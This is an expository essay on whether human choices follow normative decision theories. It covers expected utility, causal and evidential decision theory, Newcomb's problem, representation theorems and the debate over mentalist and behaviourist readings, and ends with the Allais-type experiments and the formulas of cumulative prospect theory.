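# Whether human choice follows any normative decision theory

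## What the theories require and what a match would be

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcomes. A normative theory sets out how people ought to choose. A descriptive theory sets out how they do choose, and is judged by its predictions. The best-known normative theory is expected utility theory, under which a person should weight how much she wants each possible outcome by its probability. Many economists have also used it as a rough description of how people choose, but from the 1950s onward experimenters collected choices that do not fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), researchers no longer generally regard it as descriptively adequate, though it keeps wide support as a norm.

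Counting how often people's choices violate a normative theory does not settle whether anything in their thinking corresponds to it. A person may accept a rule and still fall short of it, as most people do with diets, or may choose exactly as a rule requires without ever having thought of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares normative theories of choice to arithmetic. Peano's axioms, a short list of statements about the whole numbers, set the standard for a correct sum, but they don't describe how a child adds, and nobody would use them to teach a child to add better. Advice on how to improve belongs to a further kind of theory, which decision theorists call prescriptive. The comparison is limited because a psychologist who studies children's sums can safely presume that the children are trying to add. It is much less clear whether people who face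 a choice are trying to do anything like what expected utility theory requires, and a good part of the dispute is about that.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

Here A is an option, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is real. P is the probability the agent gives to a state, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, that is, how much the agent wants the outcome. The rule is to choose an option whose expected utility is at least as high as every alternative's.

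A bet on a fair coin pays €20 for heads and loses €10 for tails. For someone who values every euro equally, so that utility equals money, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so she should bet. If the chance of losing rose to two in three, the bet's expected utility would be 0 and she could choose either. Someone else needs his last €10 for the train home, and losing it has a utility of −25 for him. His expected utility from betting is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−25) = −2.5, so he should decline. Both choices follow the theory, which puts very few limits on what people want, so a single choice almost never counts against it. An experimenter has to look for sets of choices that no single assignment of utilities could explain.

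The numbers come from a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later took up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. She is then offered a lottery ticket that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she likes the ticket exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4), but the relative distances are not. The method presupposes that she values the ticket at its expected utility, which is just what a psychologist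 would want to test. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with this by deriving the formula from axioms, which are general conditions on a person's preferences.

Researchers disagree about what these quantities are. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes a mentalistic reading, on which degrees of belief and utilities are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic reading, on which they merely represent a person's preferences. Philosophers typically favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is preferable when the aim is to describe people. On the behaviouristic reading, the formula is an as-if model. An economist who uses it claims that people choose as if they multiplied and added, but makes no claim about what goes on in their heads. A process model describes the mental steps themselves.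 The same equation can serve as either, and evidence that refutes the process model may not refute the as-if model.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The coin bet is an easy case because accepting it has no bearing on how the coin lands. In many other choices, the act does bear on the outcome. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun if she doesn't study, so she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to ignore that her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. Suppose it is 90% if she does and 20% if she doesn't. Let passing be worth 1 with study and 5 without, and failing −8 with study and −2 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, compared with 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6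 for not studying.

So the formula needs the probability of each state given the act, and theorists have two candidates for what that means. In evidential decision theory it is the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. The act counts as news about the world, and the agent asks how likely the state is once she has learned that she does A. In causal decision theory it is the probability that S would obtain if she were to do A, and this reflects only what the act would bring about. Writing A > S for "if A were done, S would obtain", the formulas are:

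Evidential: EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

Causal: EU(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(A > S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example in which the probabilities differ. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. This result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't cause that outcome. The evidential formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work. Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Other philosophers have since formulated causal decision theory differently, some without conditionals, but all the versions give the same advice in the cases that matter here.

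Causal and evidential decision theory rarely disagree in everyday life. Studying is evidence of passing because it helps cause passing, so both theories give the student the same expected utilities. When a laboratory subject picks between gambles with stated odds, her choice neither affects the draw nor gives her any evidence about it, so both formulas reduce to the plain expected utility formula. Most of the experimental literature therefore bears on what the two theories have in common and does not help determine which of them anyone follows.

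### Newcomb's problem

Separating the theories requires a case in which an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing or left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. She knows all this, and her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box.

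| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal money. On the evidential calculation, taking one box makes it 99% probable that the opaque box is full, and taking both makes it 1% probable:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

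On the causal calculation the probability that the box is full is the same whatever she does, since her choice cannot reach back to the forecast. Call that probability p:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so the causal rule favours two boxes. With these sums, the evidential rule favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. An experimenter could therefore in principle stage the problem with an ordinary forecaster rather than one that is 99% accurate.

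Philosophers have disagreed about the right answer for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers got rich because the opaque box was already full, and that they would have done even better by taking both. They add that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty. Some causal decision theorists grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the forecast, but still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are on the table. Because of this disagreement, there is no single normative answer to compare people's reasoning with.

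The problem's structure also appears in more realistic settings. Two prisoners in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they each get 5 years. If both stay silent, they each get 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 8 years. Confessing means less time in prison whatever the other prisoner does, so a causal reasoner confesses. Now suppose the prisoners think so much alike that each is 80% confident the other will choose as she does. The evidential value of silence is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, and that of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, so an evidential reasoner stays silent.

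Medical versions have the same structure. In one, smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. A causal reasoner who enjoys smoking keeps smoking. An evidential reasoner seems bound to stop, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that she already knows whether she has the desire, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene and she may smoke too. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. The defence makes it hard to sort people by their answers to medical cases, because someone who chooses to smoke may be reasoning in either way.

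### Three ways to match

A normative theory could match people's choices, the process behind those choices, or the standards people accept, and any one of these matches can hold without the others. It matches their choices if they choose what it requires. It matches the process if they reach their choices by the steps in the formula: judging how probable and how desirable the outcomes are, weighting desirability by probability, and comparing the totals. It matches their standards if they endorse the rule on reflection, whether or not they go on to follow it.

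Someone has to choose between two bets with the same stakes, €20 to win and €10 to lose. One is on a fair coin, and the other has two chances in three of losing. If she looks only at the odds and takes the better ones, she will choose as the theory requires on every pair of this sort. This is a match in choices alone, because she hasn't multiplied the stakes by their probabilities and might well reject that way of deciding if someone explained the formula to her.

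A trainee at an insurance firm could match the theory in process alone. He weighs risks as the firm taught him, multiplying and adding in his head, but under pressure he drops a digit so often that his choices fit the theory barely better than guesses would. He also thinks the method is wrong, because he believes any risk of ruin, however small, should rule an option out.

The example of a match in accepted standards alone comes from a real case. Leonard Savage was a statistician whose axioms are among the best-known foundations of expected utility theory. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented him with some hypothetical gambles, and Savage's preferences broke his own axioms. No assignment of utilities fits those preferences, so he cannot have reached them by correctly calculating expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he decided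 on reflection that the preferences were mistaken, much like a logical inconsistency among his beliefs, and kept the axioms. He had more reason than most people to side with the axioms, and his decision doesn't show what others would conclude. He also didn't consider the standard beyond question. In a 1967 draft, he remarked that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which would be wasteful if the computing cost more than the prize.

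Testing for a match in choices takes different evidence from testing for a match in process. For choices, researchers need many decisions by the same people, in the laboratory or in ordinary life, because tastes can explain almost any single decision. Even a perfect record of choices would not show how people made them, since a rule of thumb and a full calculation can select the same option. To learn about the process, researchers also have to observe things such as which information people look at and in what order, how long they take, and what they report while thinking aloud.

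Testing whether people hold a principle as a standard requires another procedure. The experimenter shows people the principle, shows them that their choices conflict with it, and sees which of the two they give up. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky discuss people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such people may wish they chose otherwise, but whether they do is an empirical question. The paper also warns that a clever adviser can convince a client that he holds a preference he does not hold. An experimenter who presents an axiom persuasively could mislead participants in the same way.

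The distinction matters just as much for causal and evidential reasoning. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem makes the choice that evidential decision theory requires, but she may do so because she believes, despite the instructions, that her choice can still change what is in the box. In that case she is reasoning causally from a strange belief about causes, and only her choice matches evidential decision theory.

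### Three research traditions

Three bodies of psychological work supply most of the evidence. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes people as valuing gains and losses from a reference point and weighting probabilities unevenly. It competes with expected utility theory as an account of choices but keeps the general form of a weighted sum. The heuristics and biases programme, which Kahneman and Tversky also began, covers judgement as well as choice. Its researchers look for the simple rules, or heuristics, that people use in place of calculation. They identify those rules largely by the systematic errors that result, and they judge what counts as an error by logic, probability theory and expected utility. Researchers on ecological rationality, of whom Gerd Gigerenzer is the best known, dispute that standard. They hold that a rule is rational to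 the extent that it succeeds in the environment where people use it, and that a rule which ignores information can succeed very well. The idea owes much to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that economists should replace the perfectly rational agent with one that has the information and computing power of a real organism. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) draws on research by Alex Kacelnik and colleagues on animal behaviour. In that research, obeying the economists' consistency axioms was neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive. Some animals, for instance, sensibly try out actions that bring in less energy in the short term. If the same holds for people, a choice that breaks an axiom is not necessarily a mistake.

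## What theory alone can show

The consistency axioms that Gigerenzer and his colleagues reject as the measure of rationality are conditions on a person's preferences. The best-known set goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in the 1940s, and textbooks now usually give four axioms. Let L, M and N be lotteries, which are gambles whose outcomes have stated probabilities. L ≿ M means that the person likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M means that she likes L more, and L ~ M means that she is indifferent between them. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

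- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M, so pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p between 0 and 1.
- Independence: mixing the same lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them she prefers. For every N and every p above 0, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N.

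Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if the outcomes can be assigned utilities so that ranking lotteries by expected utility matches her own ranking. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, which is why Cardiff could be worth either 1 or 5 in the holiday example. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

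The holiday example also shows how the proof works. The traveller liked Bangkok exactly as much as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that such a ticket exists. Suppose she is then offered a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Bangkok, a 1/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, she won't mind if the organizer replaces the trip to Bangkok with the ticket she likes equally well. She then has a 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 = 5/8 chance of Cardiff, which equals the lottery's expected utility, and otherwise goes to Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a chance of Cardiff, and she prefers a bigger chance to a smaller one, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility even if she never calculates it.

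The theorem doesn't show whether anyone satisfies the axioms, and many people break independence in experiments. It also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 Savage proved a theorem that assumes no probabilities, about acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both a utility function and a single probability function. Many philosophers took this as a way to work out what a person believes, and how strongly, from what she prefers.

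### From preferences to minds

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can't show that an agent maximizes expected utility, because an agent whose preferences fit that description need not do so. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to endanger her, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, Savage's method would attribute to him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

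Meacham and Weisberg point out that the theorem doesn't supply a law tying preferences to beliefs and desires, so anyone who objects that no real person's preferences could diverge from their beliefs and desires in this way is assuming such a law. They add that, as a claim about actual people, the law looks false. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One could say that they get a special pleasure from large percentage discounts. But if utility includes every impulse and bias of this sort, it becomes whatever is left of preference once belief has been factored out, and the claim that people maximize it is trivial.

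Even as an approximation, the law fits people's preferences less well than several rival theories, including a later version of prospect theory. There is also no evidence that it describes how people's minds would work if their preferences satisfied the axioms, since psychologists have never studied such people. The remaining option is to make the law true by definition, by using "degree of belief" to mean the number the theorem delivers. But then anyone who breaks the axioms has no degrees of belief, so the definition is useless for describing the people we know.

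The claim about better approximations rests on experiments, and Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description. Even if those researchers were right, an agent could fit the description without having the mental states it mentions. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise points out that nothing in a representation theorem indicates that the probabilities constructed from an agent's preferences must be her degrees of belief.

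The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that preferences that fit expected utility can also fit a rule whose measure of belief isn't a probability. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility with probabilities p. A new measure of belief can be defined as b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by b, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. The total is always nine times the expected utility, so the agent's preferences fit both rules equally well. But b doesn't add up the way probabilities do. For a fair coin, heads and tails get 5.5 each, a total of 11, while "heads or tails" gets only 10.

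The recent draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends Zynda's example to several other rules. The table applies five rules to a fair-coin bet that wins €20 on heads and loses €10 on tails, for someone whose utility in the ordinary formula equals money.

| Belief in heads | How beliefs combine with utilities | Value of betting | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Multiply and add (expected utility) | 5 | 0 |
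| 5.5 | Multiply, subtract the utility once, add (Zynda's rule) | 45 | 0 |
| 3.16 | Raise each belief to the power of the utility, then multiply the results | 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | Take the square root of the belief in the better outcome, and use it to weight the gap between the two outcomes | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Multiply and add, with money worth less after heads and more after tails | 5 | 0 |

The person with a belief of 0.25 values the bet at √0.25 × 30 − 10 = 5. The person with a belief of 0.8 values money at 0.625 times its face value after heads and 2.5 times after tails, so the bet is worth 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × (−25) = 5 to her. All five people take this bet and would agree about every other bet on the coin, so someone with a complete record of their choices could not tell which of them thinks the coin is fair.

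Some of these differences may be only a matter of notation. We normally add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, but we could instead give each rod the number 10 raised to the power of its length, and multiply, without changing anything about the rods. According to *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, two rules describe the same psychology if a fixed conversion for beliefs and another for utilities turn one rule into the other. Expected utility, Zynda's rule and the rule with powers can be converted into one another this way. The rule with a belief of 0.8 can't, because €20 would have to convert to 12.5 after heads and to 50 after tails. The rule with the square root includes an attitude to risk, which expected utility theory doesn't have, so on the usual reading it describes a different psychology too.

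The paper also distinguishes having beliefs and desires from calculating with them. A person's beliefs and desires might be real and might jointly determine her preferences as the formula describes, even if she never multiplies or adds anything. Evidence that people don't do sums when they choose would therefore not show that they lack degrees of belief.

Zynda himself was more sceptical. He proposed that the only real features of belief are those common to every measure that fits the preferences. He thought these features give only an ordering, in which the agent finds one thing more likely than another but not by any particular amount. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. Nobody needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on an absurd conspiracy theory, but choosing between two absurd theories takes some thought. The natural explanation is that the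 beliefs are far apart in strength in the first case and close together in the second. This is a good reply, and it relies on how long people take to choose, which no list of preferences would contain.

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reject the argument, most closely linked to David Lewis and Donald Davidson, that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what she believes and desires. Psychologists need less than a complete account of someone's beliefs and desires. For instance, they can ask people how confident they are and check whether the answers agree with the beliefs that best fit their bets.

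### The as-if reading

Economists have mostly not needed to know which of the five rules people use in their thinking. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained why in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948). They wanted to explain why some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, paying to avoid one risk and to take on another. They proposed that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last at low incomes, more than the last over a middle range, and less again at high incomes. They didn't suppose that consumers knew this utility curve or calculated with it. They compared the consumer to an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer could predict by assuming that he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, even if he had never learned any mathematics. Friedman and Savage held that the expected utility hypothesis should be judged by whether it predicts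 a class of decisions well.

The billiards comparison shows that a model can predict behaviour without describing its causes, but it is weaker evidence that expected utility is such a model. An expert billiards player sees at once whether the ball has gone in, and years of this feedback have brought his shots close to what the formulas require. Someone who chooses an insurance policy gets no comparable signal that she has maximized her utility. An economist cannot check this independently either, because he infers her utilities from her choices. He can only test whether the utilities that fit some of her choices also predict others.

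It also matters whether the predictions must hold in unfamiliar conditions. If the player relies on a feel for his own table, he will miss shots on one with slower cloth, even though formulas adjusted for friction would predict that he makes them. A process model would predict the misses. Economists who stay close to familiar conditions can do without one. The historian of economics Ivan Moscati argues that all current models of choice under risk are as-if models, including those that their inventors present as psychology.

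### Whether utilities and degrees of belief are real

Some economists go further and hold that a model has nothing to describe correctly beyond the choices themselves. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. By that standard, all five rules in the table are the same theory.

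Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, mentalism, on which beliefs and preferences are as real as the electrons of physics. They point out that microscopes and particle detectors let scientists observe things that earlier researchers had only postulated, and argue that economists have no good reason to rule out verbal reports or physiological measurements in advance. They also argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived, and an economist could likewise use choices as the only evidence for a theory about beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List treat the mind as a higher level of description than the brain, and reject the radical proposal to explain economic behaviour by brain processes.

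These arguments refute the claim that a theory of choice can't be about the mind, but they don't establish that the quantities in expected utility theory exist. Physicists accept electrons because theories that postulate them explain a great deal that rival theories don't. A defender of utilities has to show that they likewise explain a great deal that prospect theory and simple heuristics don't, since psychology has discarded many mental states that once seemed plausible. Mentalism does provide a reason to treat records of attention, response times and reports as evidence about which theory is true.

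Okasha agrees with the mentalists when decision theory is used to describe choice, but argues that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable when the theory is used to tell people how they ought to choose. An example from Meacham and Weisberg helps show why someone might think so. Given Jones's beliefs and desires, drinking his glass of malt whisky has the highest expected utility, but he pours it down the sink. He has still broken none of the axioms, provided that his preferences as a whole fit some puritanical maximizer. So justifying expected utility theory by arguing for the axioms and then citing a representation theorem shows only that people's preferences should be consistent, not that people should act on the beliefs and desires they actually have.

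That norm is weak, and perhaps too weak. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, sets out an objection to theories that treat utility as a mere measure of preference and preference as whatever choice reveals. Such a theory can require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but it can't restrict what she does in a situation that is new to her. Jones's case supports the objection, because most people would say that he made a mistake by ignoring what he wants. Okasha's claim is therefore more convincing for the norm that the theorems can support than for the advice that people usually want from a theory of choice. The difference matters when experimenters ask people what they accept on reflection, because someone could endorse the advice to pursue what she wants in light of what she believes and still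 reject the independence axiom.

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) defends the behavioural reading for description as well, with better reasons than the older behaviourists gave. Thoma accepts that people's beliefs and desires explain what they do. If someone drinks from a mug, we say that she wanted coffee and believed there was coffee in it. But a decision model needs preferences that take in everything relevant to the choice, or else a person who wants coffee on some mornings and not on others will look inconsistent. The preference in the model is for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't late, with enough left for her flatmate, and so on. People are unlikely to have attitudes this detailed whenever they reach for a mug. Thoma concludes that such preferences are best understood as descriptions of what a person does or would choose.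 A researcher can then look for patterns in them and infer the simpler desires that explain the behaviour.

She adds that people sometimes choose from habit, sometimes on impulse and sometimes after long deliberation, and that researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A model that makes no claim about mental causes can cover all of these. Mentalists can answer the point about detail: if a preference is whatever state plays a certain role in producing behaviour, as Dietrich and List hold on Thoma's account of them, a person can have a very detailed one without ever having formulated it. The point about generality is harder to answer. But a model that fits pigeons and people equally well gives no information about how either of them decides, so the behavioural reading leaves the question of process to other evidence.

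Thoma also concedes that the model has to describe the options in a way that is consistent with the agent's beliefs about them. So to separate causal from evidential reasoners, even a behaviourist would have to find out whether a participant in Newcomb's problem believed that her choice could change what was in the opaque box.

### Which probabilities, and how people combine them

The axioms can't determine whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct. In a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery the probabilities are given, so there is no question of how to calculate them. Jeffrey's evidential theory has its own representation theorem, and causal decision theorists have proved others for their theories.

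Choices between ordinary gambles can't distinguish between them either. The states of the world in such a gamble can be described so that the agent's act has no influence on them. For example, the state might be the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. The probability that a state S would obtain if she did A is then the probability of S, P(A > S) = P(S), and the causal formula becomes the plain expected utility formula.

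The evidential formula has P(S | A) in place of P(S). If the act also gives her no evidence about the state, then P(S | A) = P(S), and the evidential formula gives the same sum. Each act then has the same expected utility under both theories, whatever the utilities are.

The states must be ones the act can't influence. Suppose a pill raises everyone's chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, from 60% to 90% for the mildly ill and from 30% to 60% for the severely ill. If all the severely ill take it and none of the mildly ill do, 60% of people recover with the pill and 60% recover without it. Recovery is then statistically independent of taking the pill, even though the pill works. A patient who doesn't know how ill she is has a causal reason to take it that the overall recovery rates don't show. Taking the pill is evidence about how ill she is, a state it doesn't influence, so causal and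 evidential decision theory can disagree.

When an experiment states the odds of a draw, a participant's choice normally neither affects the draw nor gives evidence about it. The causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory then fit the participant's choices equally well or equally badly, so no number of such choices can favor one version over the other.

Two questions about a person's choices need separate answers. The first is whether she uses probabilities that reflect only what her act would bring about or probabilities conditional on the act. The second is how she combines those probabilities with the values of the outcomes. She might multiply each value by its probability and add the results, she might distort the probabilities before using them, or she might not combine the two at all.

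Three people face Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The first calculates expected utility. The second takes an option's worse outcome and adds the gap between its two outcomes, multiplied by the square of the probability of the better one. The third looks only at each option's most likely outcome. Squaring the probability makes the second person violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. She is indifferent between €25 for certain and a 50% chance of €100, since 0.5² × 100 = 25. Independence requires her to stay indifferent if each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by €100 for certain. But she then values the first option at 25 + 0.5² × 75 = 43.75 and the second, now a 75% chance of €100, at 0.75² × 100 = 56.25.

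| How the person combines probabilities and outcomes | With probabilities conditional on the act | With causal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies and adds | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | Two boxes ($1,000 ahead) |
| Squares the chance of the better outcome | One box ($980,100 against $1,100) | Two boxes ($1,000 ahead) |
| Looks only at the most likely outcome | One box ($1,000,000 against $1,000) | Two boxes ($1,000 ahead) |

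The choice in Newcomb's problem depends on which probabilities the person uses, not on how she combines them. With causal probabilities, the opaque box is just as likely to be full whichever option she takes, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead under each of the three methods. Someone who violates expected utility theory throughout her life can still distinguish what her acts cause from what they are merely evidence of. Calculating correctly in every gamble doesn't settle the matter either, since a person who does so might use either kind of probability here.

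Some rules don't use probabilities of either kind. A cautious person who always picks the option with the best worst outcome will take both boxes, because that guarantees her $1,000 and taking one box guarantees nothing. She would still take both if she believed that her choice filled or emptied the opaque box 99% of the time, because taking one box could still leave her with nothing. Her two-boxing therefore doesn't show that she is reasoning causally. To tell her apart from a causal reasoner, an experimenter would have to vary whether participants believe their choice affects the opaque box's contents, keep the payoffs and the predictor's record the same, and see whether their choices change.

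## Experiments with stated gambles

Much of the evidence against expected utility theory as a description of human choice comes from experiments in which participants choose between two gambles with stated prizes and odds. Stating the odds means experimenters don't have to guess how likely a participant thinks each prize is. By comparing her answers to a pair of questions, they can test the theory without knowing how much she wants each prize.

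Kahneman and Tversky published the most famous pair of questions in 1979. Ninety-five people answered each one. The prizes were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family lived on about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer | Chose the riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% |

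No utility function fits both majority choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, which the theory allows because the zero point is arbitrary. Someone who prefers the certain 3,000 must have

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Someone who prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 must have

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the earlier inequality. The contradiction holds however rich or risk-averse the person is, because under the theory her utilities already reflect both. The odds in the lower row are a quarter of those in the upper row, so the lower choice is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of facing the upper one, and the independence axiom requires the same preference in both. Economists call the switch the common-ratio effect. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them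 must have switched, since 80% and 65% add up to 145%.

Allais had devised problems of this kind more than twenty years earlier. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) describes his original version. The first question is a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is a choice between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people choose the certain 100 million in the first question and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. Suppose that 500 million is worth r times as much to someone as 100 million. Taking the certain prize requires 1 > 0.1r + 0.89, so r must be below 1.1, but taking the 10% chance of 500 million requires 0.1r > 0.11, so r must be above 1.1.

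People may switch because they give extra weight to certainty, which is the usual explanation, or because they strongly dislike ending up with nothing. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, because in both pairs of questions every option except the certain one can leave a person with nothing.

### Prospect theory's formula

Prospect theory was Kahneman and Tversky's explanation for choices like these. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it into the version that most researchers now use, cumulative prospect theory. It has a value function v, which applies to gains and losses instead of total wealth, and a weighting function w, which replaces probabilities with decision weights. With the median figures that they estimated, these are:

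v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The exponent of 0.88 means each extra dollar adds a little less value than the last. Multiplying losses by 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones, so a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055 and a 99% chance about 0.91. The curve for losses has the same form, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. If this parameter were 1, the weights would equal the probabilities.

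Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, none of whom had special training in decision theory. In three one-hour sessions, a computer showed the students gambles, each alongside seven sure amounts, and they chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the sure amount they liked as much as the gamble. The median student treated a 5% chance of winning $100 as worth $14, and a 95% chance as worth only $78. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as bad as a sure loss of $84. So people took risks for unlikely gains and to escape likely losses, but avoided risk when gains were likely or losses unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman found this fourfold pattern in 22 of the 25 students. The median student needed a possible win of at least $202 to accept a gamble with an even chance of losing $100.

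Applied to the 1979 questions, the formula gives a value of 1,148 to winning 3,000 and 1,478 to winning 4,000.

| Choice | Weight on the 3,000 | Value of the safer option | Weight on the 4,000 | Value of the riskier option | Riskier divided by safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or 4,000 at 80% | 1 | 1,148 | 0.607 | 898 | 0.78 |
| 3,000 at 25%, or 4,000 at 20% | 0.291 | 334 | 0.261 | 386 | 1.16 |

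The theory therefore predicts the switch. In each row, the chance of winning 4,000 is four fifths of the chance of winning 3,000. Weighting lowers that ratio to 0.61 when the 3,000 is certain and raises it to 0.90 when both prizes are unlikely. An expected utility maximizer with the same value function but without the weighting would take the riskier option both times, because 0.8 × 1,478 is slightly more than 1,148.

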